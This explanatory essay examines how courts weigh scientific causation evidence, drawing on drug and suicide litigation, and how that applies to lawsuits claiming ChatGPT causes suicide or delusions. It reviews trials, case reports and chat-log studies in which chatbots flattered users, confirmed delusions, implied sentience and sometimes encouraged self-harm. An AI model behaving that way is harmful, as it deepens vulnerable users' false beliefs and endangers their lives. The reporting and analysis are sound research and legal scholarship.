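Researchers begin by comparing the rate of a harm among people who used a product with the rate among similar people who did not. The first rate divided by the second is the relative risk. Suppose six of 1,000 people faint after taking a new hay fever tablet, and three of 1,000 similar people faint after taking a dummy pill. The relative risk is 2, although the tablet would account for only three extra faints per 1,000 people.

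The tablet might not have caused any of the faints. With only nine in all, chance could easily have produced the difference between the groups. Statisticians express this uncertainty with a 95 per cent confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that would capture the true value in about 95 of every 100 such studies. Here the interval for the relative risk runs from roughly 0.5 to 8, so the results are compatible with anything from halving the risk of fainting to multiplying it by eight. If each group had 10,000 people, with 60 faints against 30, the relative risk would still be 2, but the interval would shrink to between 1.3 and 3.1. Researchers would call that result statistically significant because the interval excludes 1, the value for no difference.

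Statistical significance accounts only for chance, not for bias or confounding. Bias is a flaw in how researchers chose their subjects or gathered their data, and it can produce a precise but wrong answer. For instance, many of the acetaminophen studies relied on mothers to report what they had taken, which people can forget. A confounder is a factor that affects both exposure and harm and can create a false link between them. A pregnant woman with a fever may take acetaminophen, and the fever itself may affect the baby. Similarly, someone who is becoming depressed may spend more time with a chatbot and also be more likely to attempt suicide.

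A randomised trial is the best protection against confounders. Researchers randomly assign people to the drug or a dummy pill, so fevers and depression should be about equally common in both groups. But they can't ethically give pregnant women a drug to see whether it harms their babies, so the human evidence on acetaminophen comes from observational studies.

That leaves indirect methods, such as comparing siblings, who share many of their genes. Two teams did this in the same population. The earlier team found a link with symptoms of ADHD that persisted between siblings, but the later team found no such link with diagnoses. Another team found that a father's use of the painkiller before conception also went with ADHD in the child. His painkillers can't reach the womb, which suggests that genes or family habits might explain the link with the mother's use. The families' main expert, the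 epidemiologist Andrea Baccarelli, replied that couples often share a medicine cabinet, so the father's use might indicate what the mother took. The trial judge dismissed that as speculation, but the Second Circuit regarded it as the kind of argument scientists have all the time.

### From association to cause

In 1965 the British statistician Austin Bradford Hill described nine things to consider before concluding that an association reflects causation. Experts in drug cases still organise their reports around these Bradford Hill considerations.

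| Consideration | Question |
|---|---|
| Strength | How much more common is the harm among exposed people? |
| Consistency | Do different researchers find the link in different groups of people? |
| Specificity | Does the exposure go with one harm or with many? |
| Temporality | Did the exposure come before the harm? |
| Dose-response | Does more exposure bring more harm? |
| Plausibility | Is there a believable mechanism? |
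| Coherence | Does a causal link fit what researchers already know about the harm? |
| Experiment | Does the harm become rarer when exposure stops? |
| Analogy | Do similar exposures cause similar harms? |

Exposure must come before the harm, but no other item on Hill's list is essential. Hill thought researchers could not insist on a plausible mechanism, because "What is biologically plausible depends upon the biological knowledge of the day". Specificity carries little weight for a harm with many causes, such as suicide. A strong association supports causation because only a powerful confounder could produce it alone, but weak associations can also be causal. Baccarelli pointed out that epidemiologists generally accept that second-hand smoke causes lung cancer, although the relative risk is lower than some of those in the acetaminophen studies.

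An expert must explain how much weight each consideration on the list gets, not just count how many are met. Robert Cabrera, another of the families' experts, concluded that acetaminophen met every consideration except specificity, but he did not explain how he weighted them. The Second Circuit upheld his exclusion. A juror who disagreed with him about consistency, for example, could not have told whether his conclusion still held.

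Dose is hard to establish for chatbots. None of the acetaminophen studies recorded how many milligrams the mothers took, so researchers counted days of use, and the appeal court accepted this. Faegre Drinker's *Significant Drug & Device Developments of 2025* (2025) describes a ruling on a worker who blamed his prostate cancer on the Deepwater Horizon clean-up. The federal appeal court in that case said an expert need not name an exact threshold dose, but it still excluded the worker's expert for not tying his cancer to any particular chemical.

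An expert in a chatbot case could measure dose in hours or messages, and OpenAI's records should be far more accurate than a mother's memory of the painkillers she took. But the families blame what ChatGPT wrote, so this would be a crude measure, since an hour spent on homework would count the same as an hour spent discussing death.

### What the judge decides

The modern federal test for expert evidence comes from litigation over Bendectin, a morning sickness drug that Merrell Dow withdrew in 1983. More than 30 million pregnant women had taken it, and about 2,000 families sued. About 3 in every 100 babies have a serious birth defect, so roughly 900,000 of the women who took Bendectin would have had an affected child even if the drug were harmless.

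The epidemiology gave the plaintiffs almost no support. By the time the dispute reached the US Supreme Court, the company's expert could cite more than 30 published studies covering over 130,000 patients, none of which had found that Bendectin caused birth defects. A 1994 analysis pooled the research and estimated a relative risk of 0.95, with a confidence interval of 0.88 to 1.04. Birth defects did not become rarer after the drug left the American market, but more women went to hospital with severe nausea. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the same combination of ingredients again in 2013.

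Several juries nevertheless found for families who sued over Bendectin, though appeal courts overturned most of those verdicts. These cases are a good reason not to treat the growing number of suits against OpenAI as strong evidence that its chatbot causes harm, since lawsuits lack a comparison group of people who didn't use the product.

In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993), the parents of two boys relied on eight experts, who drew on animal and test-tube studies, the drug's chemical structure, and their own recalculations of published data. The lower courts rejected this evidence because the methods were not generally accepted among scientists. The Supreme Court replaced that test with a broader one, under which a judge must check that the testimony is relevant and has a reliable foundation. The judge can consider whether anyone has tested the theory, whether other scientists have reviewed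 it, its known error rate, and how widely the field accepts it. When the case returned to the appeal court, the boys' experts failed the new test too.

In *Daubert*, the Supreme Court told judges to assess an expert's method, not the conclusion, but it soon weakened that distinction in *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997). An electrician blamed his lung cancer partly on chemicals called PCBs, and his experts relied on studies in which infant mice had received massive doses. The Court held that a judge can reject an opinion when there is "too great an analytical gap" between the data and the conclusion. It also told appeal courts to defer to the trial judge, which makes a decision to exclude expert testimony hard to overturn.

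Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence now contains the test for admitting expert testimony. Its drafters tightened the rule in December 2023 because they thought too many judges were leaving basic flaws in an expert's reasoning for juries to assess. The side offering the expert must show that the opinion more likely than not rests on enough facts, uses reliable methods and "reflects a reliable application" of those methods to the case. It doesn't have to show that the opinion is probably right.

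California has its own test for expert opinions, from *Sargon*. A judge excludes an opinion if it relies on a type of material that an expert could not reasonably rely on, if the material doesn't support the expert's reasons, or if the opinion is speculative. The judge must not choose between competing experts or settle a scientific controversy. In *Sargon*, a small dental implant company sued a university for failing to complete a clinical trial. The company had never made more than $101,000 profit in a year, but its accountant compared it with six multinationals and put its lost profits at between $200 million and over $1 billion. The California Supreme Court upheld the trial judge's decision to exclude this as speculation.

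A psychiatrist could offer the same expert testimony in two lawsuits over the deaths of Stein-Erik Soelberg and his mother. *Sargon* governs such testimony in the bank's suit for her estate in state court, and Rule 702 governs it in the Lyons suit in federal court, so one judge could admit the testimony and the other exclude it.

### One trial, or no trial at all

Two recent California appeals show how much scientific evidence a family needs to establish that a product can cause harm. In *Onglyza Product Cases* (2023), patients alleged that saxagliptin, a diabetes drug, had caused heart failure. Their main evidence was SAVOR, a randomised trial of about 16,500 patients. In the trial, 3.5 per cent of patients on the drug went into hospital for heart failure, compared with 2.8 per cent of those on a placebo. The risk was about 27 per cent higher with the drug, with a confidence interval of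 7 to 51 per cent.

That is a stronger result than any chatbot plaintiff is likely to have for some time, and it still wasn't enough. The SAVOR researchers had tested many outcomes, and someone who tests 20 at the usual threshold should expect about one false alarm even if the drug does nothing. They called the finding unexpected and wanted other studies to confirm it. The patients' expert, a cardiologist, admitted that it could have been chance but treated it as proof of causation. *Social Media Cases* (2025), a Los Angeles County Superior Court ruling on experts in the social media litigation, recounts that he left out observational studies in people that had found no link. He used animal studies, though he conceded he wasn't qualified to analyse them. The appeal court found fault with his handling of six of the nine Bradford Hill considerations.

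The patients also had a biostatistician, who concluded that the data showed a significant increase in hospital admissions (Daily Journal, 2023). But an association alone was not enough to take the case to a jury. According to the Contra Costa County Bar Association's (2024) summary, the court held that the patients needed an expert to say that the drug was capable of causing heart failure, and that the trial judge was entitled to refuse them time to find a new one. The FDA had added a heart failure warning to the drug's label in 2016, but a regulator can reasonably act on a suspicion, while a plaintiff has to show that causation is probable.

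Eight months after *Onglyza*, a different panel of judges reached the opposite result on what looks like thinner evidence. Melvin Garner operated trains for about 40 years and died of non-Hodgkin's lymphoma, a blood cancer, in 2014. His son blamed diesel exhaust. The trial judge excluded three experts because they could not cite a study concluding that diesel exhaust causes this cancer. In *Garner v. BNSF Railway Company* (2024), the California Court of Appeal reversed that ruling and held that experts do not need a study that states their exact conclusion.

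The court reasoned that epidemiological studies identify associations, and that experts have to judge whether those associations are causal. When the evidence is limited, some gap between the data and the opinion is inevitable. Lawyers for the families suing OpenAI will surely quote, as the court did, a federal decision saying that the "first several victims of a new toxic tort" should not lose their day in court because scientists have not finished their work.

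*Garner* may help them less than that line suggests. The son sued under a federal railway statute that makes an employer liable if its negligence played any part in the death, however small. The railway also submitted no expert evidence with its motions to exclude. OpenAI is unlikely to do the same, although the court added that contrary studies would not necessarily have justified exclusion.

More importantly, the experts had considerable evidence to work with. California and the World Health Organization's cancer agency both classify diesel exhaust as a human carcinogen. Some studies had found more lymphomas among exposed workers, and benzene, which is in the exhaust, damages bone marrow. One expert, Andrew Salmon, estimated that exposure like Garner's would cause between 2,864 and 3,875 extra cancers of all kinds per million people. That increase is small compared with an American's ordinary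 lifetime cancer risk of roughly 40 per cent, so the estimate is much better evidence that the exhaust can cause cancer than that it caused Garner's.

Salmon had to get from the claim that a product causes cancers to the claim that it causes lymphoma. A psychiatrist testifying against OpenAI would have less to build on, since no agency classifies conversation with software as a cause of suicide. But the two appeals suggest that the size of the literature matters less than how the expert treats it. The cardiologist in *Onglyza* had a large randomised trial but ignored the human studies with contrary results. Garner's experts drew on several kinds of evidence and explained why each was relevant.

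### Drugs suspected of causing suicide

Families blamed medicines for suicides long before they blamed chatbots. Those cases have the same central problem, because people often take a psychiatric drug when they are already at risk of suicide.

In 2001 a Wyoming jury heard that Donald Schell had killed his wife, his daughter, his granddaughter and himself after two days on the antidepressant Paxil. It found that the drug was a cause and put 80 per cent of the fault on the manufacturer. The psychiatrist David Healy had testified for the relatives. The following year, he was the expert for the parents of Matthew Miller, a 13-year-old in Kansas who died by suicide about a week after starting Zoloft, a related drug. The judge appointed two independent scientists to examine Healy's methods, which they criticised. She excluded his testimony, the Millers lost, and an appeal court upheld her decision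 early in 2004.

Later that year the FDA finished pooling 24 paediatric trials of nine drugs, which *Suicidality in Pediatric Patients Treated With Antidepressant Drugs* (Hammad, Laughren and Racoosin, 2006) describes. The trials covered 4,582 patients. The companies had designed them to test whether the drugs worked, and had recorded suicidal behaviour inconsistently, so the FDA had specialists at Columbia University reclassify each incident without knowing whether the patient had taken the drug or a placebo. About 4 per cent of patients on a drug had suicidal thoughts or behaviour, against 2 per cent on placebo. The relative risk was 1.95, with a confidence interval of 1.28 to 2.98. Only one trial had shown a statistically significant increase by itself.

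The FDA ordered a boxed warning on the label, its most prominent type of warning. Nobody in the trials had died by suicide, so the analysis could not show that the drugs increase deaths, or that Zoloft caused Matthew's. But a judge considering Healy's testimony after the FDA had finished would have had much better evidence to compare it with. A later FDA analysis of nearly 100,000 adults found that the effect depended heavily on age. The drugs appeared to raise the risk of suicidal behaviour in people under 25 and lower it in people over 65. Lawyers for teenage ChatGPT users could also point out that an average across all users can hide a danger to some of them.

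In the litigation over Neurontin, an epilepsy drug that doctors also prescribed for pain and bipolar disorder, the FDA's analysis came out in time to help the plaintiffs. In 2008 the agency pooled 199 trials of 11 epilepsy drugs, with almost 44,000 patients. Suicidal thoughts or behaviour occurred in 0.43 per cent of patients on a drug and 0.24 per cent of those on a placebo. Four people on the drugs died by suicide and nobody on a placebo did, but the FDA thought four deaths were too few to support any conclusion about suicide itself.

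Pfizer, which sold Neurontin, objected that the increase the FDA found came from the whole group of drugs. Neurontin's own trials had produced only a handful of incidents, too few to show anything. In 2009 Judge Patti Saris in Massachusetts still allowed testimony from the plaintiffs' experts, who had combined the FDA's result with a theory about how the drug might lower brain chemicals that affect mood. The next year a federal jury in Tennessee heard the case of a retired minister's suicide and found for Pfizer. An expert in a chatbot case may face the same objection that Pfizer raised, because a study of one company's model, or of last year's version, may not apply to the one the user was talking to.

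The courts acted on Chantix, a drug that helps people stop smoking, well before the best evidence arrived. After it went on sale in 2006, patients and doctors reported depression, violent behaviour and suicides. Such reports can't establish a relative risk. Smokers already have a higher suicide rate than other people, and giving up nicotine can cause low mood. The FDA nevertheless added a boxed warning in 2009 and told Pfizer to run a large safety trial.

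By 2012, more than 2,000 people had sued Pfizer. That year, Judge Inge Johnson in Alabama refused to exclude the plaintiffs' general causation experts. Pfizer had argued that its existing trials showed no statistically significant increase in suicidal behaviour. Johnson cited a 2011 securities case in which the Supreme Court had remarked that experts can sometimes infer causation without statistical significance. Pfizer began settling just before the first trial and set aside $273 million for the claims.

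Researchers published the results of the safety trial, EAGLES, in 2016. They had randomly assigned 8,144 smokers to Chantix, another drug, nicotine patches or a placebo. Among people with no psychiatric history, 1.3 per cent of those on Chantix had a serious psychiatric reaction, compared with 2.4 per cent of those on the placebo. Among people with such a history, the figures were 6.5 per cent and 4.9 per cent, a difference that chance could explain. The only suicide was in the placebo group. The FDA removed the boxed warning that December.

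EAGLES makes the plaintiffs' theory much less likely but doesn't quite refute it. About 2,000 people took Chantix in the trial, and none died by suicide. When a harm doesn't occur in a group, statisticians estimate the highest plausible risk by dividing three by the group's size, which gives about 1 in 700 here. A drug that caused one extra suicide per 5,000 users would almost certainly have escaped notice in EAGLES, yet it would cause 200 deaths per million users. The confidence interval for people with a psychiatric history also includes increases of up to 3.6 reactions per hundred people.

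Johnson had to rule on the evidence that existed in 2012, and she decided only that a jury could hear the experts, not that Chantix caused suicide. But such a decision can make settling sensible for a company facing thousands of suits. Pfizer settled, and it did not get its money back when the clinical trial later came out in its favour. The Millers lost just before the FDA published evidence that would have helped them, and a family usually can't bring its case again when the science changes.

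Courts may decide the cases against OpenAI at an even earlier stage of the research. The FDA could order Pfizer to run the EAGLES trial because Chantix is a medicine, but Faegre Drinker notes that general-purpose chatbots fall outside the agency's oversight, even though people use them for their mental health.

### How strict should the judge be?

The acetaminophen ruling has reopened the argument over how closely a judge should examine an expert's reasoning. Most of the studies of autism and ADHD reported relative risks between 1 and 2. One that measured the drug in newborns' first stools found 2.43 for ADHD, with a confidence interval of 1.41 to 4.21, but it did not control for genes or for the mother's reason for taking the drug. The trial judge, Denise Cote, examined such weaknesses in detail and concluded that Baccarelli had picked the evidence that suited him.

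The Second Circuit thought Cote had taken over the jury's job. For example, she had objected that Baccarelli analysed autism and ADHD together although they are separate diagnoses. The appeal court replied that other scientists, the FDA and even Johnson & Johnson's own staff had grouped such conditions. Cote had also faulted him for relying on hypotheses about how the drug might affect the brain, but the Bradford Hill method requires only a plausible hypothesis. The court said that a jury could hear his side because reasonable scientists disagree about the evidence, and it repeatedly denied that it was endorsing his conclusion.

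By then the question had become political. The US health department had publicised a possible link, and the plaintiffs sent its press release to the appeal court. Reed Smith's *There is no established causation between acetaminophen and autism* replied that, according to the FDA itself, nobody had established a causal relationship. That statement and the appeal court's ruling can both be right, because a court can find an expert's opinion reliable enough for a jury to hear before scientists agree that it is true.

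Defence lawyers think the ruling undoes the 2023 reform. Alexander (2026), in *Second Circuit Disappoints with Big Reversal*, argues that the court asked whether the experts' methods were generally accepted when it should have asked whether they applied those methods reliably and had enough evidence. Law360's *Tylenol Maker Seeks 2nd Circ. Relook In Autism, ADHD Suits* reports that Kenvue, which now makes Tylenol, and several retailers asked the court to reconsider, arguing that it had improperly restricted the trial judge's "gatekeeping role". The court refused (Law360, *2nd Circ. Denies Rehearing In Tylenol Autism Suits*).

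The wording of Rule 702 supports Alexander, because it makes the judge responsible for checking how an expert applied a method. But the Second Circuit still required judges to take a "hard look" at an expert's reasoning without deciding who is right, and admitted that this is "easier said than done". The disagreement is about which mistake is worse. A lenient judge may expose a company to enormous pressure to settle over a harmless product, as may have happened with Chantix, while a strict one may dismiss every injured family's claim at once, including claims that later research would have supported.

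The ruling doesn't bind the courts handling the OpenAI cases, but those courts may lean the same way. *Garner* is a California precedent that relied on lenient Ninth Circuit decisions, and the federal judge in the Lyons case must follow the Ninth Circuit's rulings.

Even under a lenient standard, a chatbot expert could easily repeat the errors that led the court to exclude two of the acetaminophen experts. Stan Louie, a professor of clinical pharmacy, testified that taking the drug for at least 28 days in pregnancy doubled the risk of autism and ADHD. The studies he cited had compared women who took none with women who took it for between about 28 days and the whole pregnancy, so the doubling was an average across that group and was weak evidence of the risk at 28 days. Two of the studies had not looked at autism. Similarly, a psychiatrist who found more delusions among people who talk to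 ChatGPT for over two hours a day could not conclude that two hours is dangerous, because people who talk to it for ten might account for the whole increase. The psychiatrist also could not assume that the finding applies to suicide.

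## What research shows about whether chatbots can cause suicide or delusions

Nobody seems to have published a trial that randomly assigned people to use or avoid a chatbot and then counted suicides or psychotic episodes. An expert testifying against OpenAI would have to base an opinion about general causation on psychiatric records, chat logs, surveys and trials that measured milder outcomes. This evidence is stronger for delusions than for suicide, but for both harms it is weaker than the 24 pooled trials behind the FDA's warning on antidepressants.

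### Trials of loneliness and attachment

The best-known trial, by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, is reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). The researchers asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text or one of two kinds of voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice. By the end, the people who talked to ChatGPT longest each day were lonelier, saw less of other people and depended more on the chatbot.

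A family's expert would want to cite that result, but the researchers did not randomise how long anyone talked. Someone whose relationship ended in the second week might have talked more and become lonelier because of the breakup. The randomised comparisons had less dramatic results. People assigned personal topics ended up slightly lonelier but less dependent than those who could choose any topic, and voice users were slightly less lonely than text users. Everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so it can't show what would have happened without one. The average participant talked for only about five minutes a day, and the heaviest user for 28.

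Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, came closer to testing the families' theory because they varied how the chatbot behaved. They altered the internal calculations of an open model, Llama 3.1, to make five versions, ranging from cold and formal to eager to befriend the user. 2,028 British adults each talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

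The friendlier versions left people about 6 points sadder on a 100-point scale when conversations ended, and more eager to seek AI companionship in future. But they had no detectable effect on emotional health, a score combining depression, anxiety and general wellbeing. The confidence interval ran from 0.05 standard deviations worse to 0.05 better (a standard deviation measures how widely people's scores are spread), so a large average effect is very unlikely.

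A few people can still be seriously harmed without it showing in the average. If a friendly manner made one user in 10,000 suicidal, a trial of this size would probably not include anyone affected. Kirk and colleagues did find that some people came to want the chatbot more while liking it less, a pattern that resembles dependence. They estimated that one extra person showed this pattern for every 23 who got a friendly version instead of a cold one.

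Sycophancy is the alleged defect in most of the suits over GPT-4o. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) tested its effects in five experiments with 3,075 people, reported in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. One experiment lasted three weeks, and by the end of it, people with a sycophantic chatbot were almost as likely to take a personal problem to it as to close friends and family, and were less satisfied with their social lives. When offered a choice, most people preferred the sycophantic style because it made them feel understood.

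In the summer of 2026, another team paid 625 regular users to give up ChatGPT and other AI assistants for either 14 days or one day, and blocked the main ones in their browsers (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*). The people who stopped for two weeks became less lonely by a tenth of a standard deviation, which is a small effect. If the two groups had started equally lonely, a random person from the 14-day group would be less lonely than a random person from the one-day group about 53 times in 100. The 14-day group's emotional state did not change detectably.

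This trial has the comparison that the OpenAI and MIT trial lacked, but the participants knew which group they were in and reported their own loneliness. More people dropped out of the one-day group (26 per cent) than the 14-day group (14 per cent), which can distort a result this small. Most participants used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks, so the trial is weak evidence about people who confide in the chatbot every night.

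None of these trials measured suicide or delusions. If a psychiatrist testified that a chatbot can cause suicide because it makes people slightly lonelier, the defendant could object under *Joiner* that the gap between the data and the opinion is too great.

### Psychiatric records and case reports

The Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard suggested in 2023 that chatbots might bring on delusions in people prone to psychosis, but he had only hypothetical examples. His group later searched the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients in central Denmark for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and common misspellings. They read all 181 matching notes, which covered 126 patients, and judged that chatbot use might have harmed 38 of those patients. Eleven of the 38 had delusions, and six had suicidal thoughts or had harmed themselves. Another 32 patients seemed to be using chatbots in ways that might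 help, such as to understand their symptoms.

These counts can't establish how common the harm is, because nobody had systematically asked the patients about chatbots. Østergaard says in Aarhus University's *New research* that the study does not document a direct causal relationship. He attributes part of the rise in cases to staff becoming more aware of the technology, though he thinks most cases have gone unnoticed.

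Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) did a similar but larger study, *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*. They searched the notes of 215,712 people who had received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee and found 28 patients with a diagnosed psychotic disorder whose symptoms had apparently got worse with chatbot use. Seventeen of the 28 were in their first psychotic episode, compared with three of 17 psychotic patients who had used AI harmlessly.

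Bergson and colleagues infer that people may be especially vulnerable early in the illness. That is plausible, but doctors may also take a fuller history from new patients and so hear more about their chatbot use. The researchers judged that the chatbot had amplified existing or emerging symptoms in 18 of the 28 patients and had set off new symptoms in only three, who had previously been healthy. Those three cases matter most to plaintiffs who say they were well before they started talking to ChatGPT.

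Twenty-four of the 28 cases date from after the release of GPT-4o in May 2024. This is weaker evidence against GPT-4o than a lawyer could make it seem, because the period after the release covers 23 of the roughly 40 months the researchers searched, and far more people were using ChatGPT by then. The researchers say their design cannot establish causation.

Case reports give more detail about fewer people. The most useful to plaintiffs concerns a Danish student in his twenties with no personal or family history of mental illness. He uploaded about 200 pages of his diary to ChatGPT and asked for a psychological assessment. Over the following weeks, he came to believe that he belonged to a secret resistance movement and could predict the stock market well enough to protect Europe from American tariffs. ChatGPT kept encouraging him, and he was eventually admitted to a psychiatric ward. He and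 his psychiatrist, who later read the whole chat log, both think he would not have become ill without ChatGPT.

Other explanations are possible. The student was finishing a thesis, close relatives were seriously ill, and a first episode of mania often comes at about his age. He also kept talking to ChatGPT in hospital while his symptoms seemed to ease. But he said afterwards that he was still psychotic when he left and had known what to say to get out, so the timing of his recovery is weak evidence either way.

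In most of the other published cases, the patient had a more obvious risk factor. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a British man in his thirties who became psychotic after taking several drugs. The chatbot confirmed his delusions and contradicted medical advice, but the drugs are more likely to have caused the illness. A 26-year-old American woman who believed she could communicate with her dead brother had depression, was taking a stimulant and had hardly slept.

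Press reports are even less reliable. *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots* found 71 news articles about only 36 people, and no clinician had verified most of their stories. Counting headlines can therefore overstate the number of separate cases.

### What the chat logs add

A chat log can show how a belief developed from one message to the next, which a medical note can't. For *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) collected 391,562 messages from 19 people who said that a chatbot had harmed them psychologically. They had another language model label the messages and checked a sample by hand, agreeing with its labels 78 per cent of the time.

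The 19 users expressed delusional thinking in 15.5 per cent of their messages. The chatbots implied that they were sentient in 21 per cent of theirs. The paper gives two figures for the share of chatbot messages that were sycophantic, one above 70 per cent and the other above 80 per cent. The researchers confirmed that users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm in 69 messages. The chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help after 56 per cent of these messages, and encouraged or assisted self-harm after 10 per cent. One of the users died by suicide while messaging a chatbot.

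These figures describe people who had already come to harm. Many came from a support group, and Moore and colleagues excluded logs that showed no sign of delusions. That was reasonable for studying how delusional conversations unfold, but the sample therefore includes nobody who received the same flattery and stayed well. If chatbots flatter everybody in 70 per cent of their messages, finding that rate among deluded users does not help explain what made them deluded.

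*The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) statistically analyses what appear to be largely the same logs. It compares a model in which only the user's delusions influence the chatbot's replies with one in which the influence runs both ways. The two-way model fitted the messages much better, which supports the idea that the chatbot did more than echo the user. But an expert who cited both papers as independent evidence would be counting the same few people twice, and neither paper can show that these users would have been well without a chatbot.

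A plausible theory explains how sycophancy could mislead even a sensible person. Suppose a user, Ruth, thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that she has found an error in modern physics. She also thinks that an informed listener would be twice as likely to agree with her if she were right. Each independent sign of agreement should double her odds. They start at 1 to 9, and after five agreements they are 32 to 9, a probability of 78 per cent. Ruth's arithmetic is correct, but she has treated the chatbot as an informed listener when it would have agreed with her whether or not she was right.

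*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) develops a formal version of this idea. In its simulations, users who revise their beliefs exactly as probability theory requires can still become increasingly confident in a false belief. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) tested a similar idea on real people, who had to work out a hidden rule with a chatbot's help. The default chatbot made them more confident without bringing them any closer to the right answer.

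This makes the mechanism plausible, but being wrong about a puzzle is very different from having a delusion, which psychiatrists define as a fixed belief that does not yield to contrary evidence. Ruth would presumably change her mind if a physicist showed her the mistake. Nobody has yet shown experimentally that a chatbot can turn an ordinary error into a belief that survives such a correction, and trying to would be unethical.

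### Surveys and reverse causation

*Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults* reports a survey of 20,847 people in which daily users of AI had 30 per cent higher odds of at least moderate depression. The survey asked about use and mood at the same time, so it could not show which came first. Depression might lead people to seek support from chatbots (reverse causation). *Generative AI as a de facto mental health provider* cites surveys in which about 24 per cent of American adults had used chatbots for mental health support, compared with nearly 49 per cent of those who already had mental health problems. That difference alone would make mental health problems more common among chatbot users, even if chatbots were harmless.

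Studies that follow people over time help establish causation, but their results don't always favour the plaintiffs. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health*, a review, describes a large study in which depression and anxiety predicted later dependence on AI. For *Living with AI Companions* (2026), researchers surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI and contacted them again about a year later. People who kept using it for companionship tended to have lower wellbeing afterwards, apparently because they spent less time with other people. Only 439 users answered the second survey, and the researchers could only estimate the effect of losing the rest by using a statistical correction.

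Reverse causation is especially troublesome with delusions. Mania makes people sleep less, talk more and write at great length, so a man in its early stages may send a chatbot thousands of messages because he is ill. Psychosis can also develop for months before anyone diagnoses it, so a person's heaviest chatbot use may come after the illness began but before the diagnosis. A researcher with only the medical record would then wrongly conclude that the heavy use came before the illness. The chat log might help establish the order if a psychiatrist can find an early message that already shows signs of the illness.

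In the most alarming survey result, 14.7 per cent of 3,466 American teenagers said that a chatbot had encouraged them to harm themselves, according to the same review of adolescent mental health. Researchers can't check such answers without the chat logs, and a teenager might count a clumsy or sarcastic reply as encouragement. The survey also doesn't show what the teenagers did next. But if even a small fraction of these reports are accurate, plaintiffs would have little trouble proving that chatbots sometimes encourage self-harm.

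### Evidence that chatbots help

OpenAI can point to people who say a chatbot kept them alive. In a 2024 survey of 1,006 students who used Replika, a companion app, Bethanie Maples and colleagues found that 3 per cent credited it with stopping their suicidal thoughts. This evidence has the same weakness as the plaintiffs' stories. The students may be sincere, but suicidal thoughts often pass, and nobody knows how many of these students would have recovered without the app. A judge who accepts either group's testimony about what would otherwise have happened can't easily dismiss the other's.

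Trials of chatbots built for therapy provide stronger evidence. *The Digital Mirror* describes a trial of 210 patients by Heinz and colleagues, in which those who used a therapy chatbot for a month improved more than those on a waiting list. A waiting list is a weak comparison, however, because people on it know they are getting no treatment.

Some of the other research is much weaker. Hull, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health*, reported large falls in depression and anxiety among 299 users of a chatbot from Slingshot AI, which helped run the study. The study had no comparison group, and people who sign up for help when they feel terrible often feel better ten weeks later anyway. *The use of chatbots as interventions for mental health conditions* summarises a review of nine studies on students. The benefit for depression ranged from negligible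 to large, and the reviewers rated five of the studies as poor. Østergaard told his university that he is "not impressed" by the therapy trials so far.

Companion chatbots can also ease loneliness for a while. According to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), talking to one relieved loneliness about as much as talking to a human stranger, though in another study daily texts from a human peer worked better. Zhao and colleagues found that people felt less lonely after giving up AI. These findings are compatible because chatbot conversations can comfort someone in the short term but, over a month, replace phone calls that would have helped more.

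None of this rules out general causation. A chatbot could help most of its users and endanger a few, just as antidepressants seem to affect young and old patients differently. The therapy trials also tested purpose-built products. An expert who relied on them to defend GPT-4o would face the objection Pfizer raised over Neurontin, that results for other products in the same class don't establish the effects of the product at issue.

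### OpenAI's estimates and the base rate

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations*, published in October 2025, estimates that about 0.07 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. About 0.15 per cent have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.15 per cent seem unusually attached to the chatbot, with some overlap between the groups. AFP's *OpenAI says a million ChatGPT users talk about suicide* (2025) calculated that, with more than 800 million weekly users, the suicide figure comes to about 1.2 million people a week.

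OpenAI warns that its detection system produces false positives, which can make up a large share of the people flagged when a condition is rare. Suppose five users in every 10,000 are psychotic or manic, and the system detects four of them. If it also wrongly flags one in every 3,000 healthy users, that adds about three more. The total of seven in 10,000 matches OpenAI's figure of 0.07 per cent, but nearly half of those flagged would be well. The system could also miss people who hide their symptoms or describe them indirectly.

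Even a perfect count would not establish cause. Schizophrenia alone affects about one person in 300 worldwide, so some of ChatGPT's users would show signs of psychosis even if the software had no effect. To find out whether ChatGPT causes psychosis, researchers would have to compare its users with similar people who don't use it.

The same problem affects the deaths. More than 720,000 people die by suicide worldwide each year, according to *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation*, or about 9 in every 100,000. Suppose that ChatGPT's users are typical of the world's population and that the chatbot has no effect on any of them. The expected number of suicides among 800 million users is then:

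800,000,000 × 9 ÷ 100,000 = 72,000 a year

That is nearly 1,400 a week. The United States had about 49,000 suicides in 2023, according to *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps*. At the US rate, which is higher, there would be nearly 120,000 suicides a year among ChatGPT's users. These figures are rough because ChatGPT's users aren't typical of any population, but the true number is surely in the tens of thousands.

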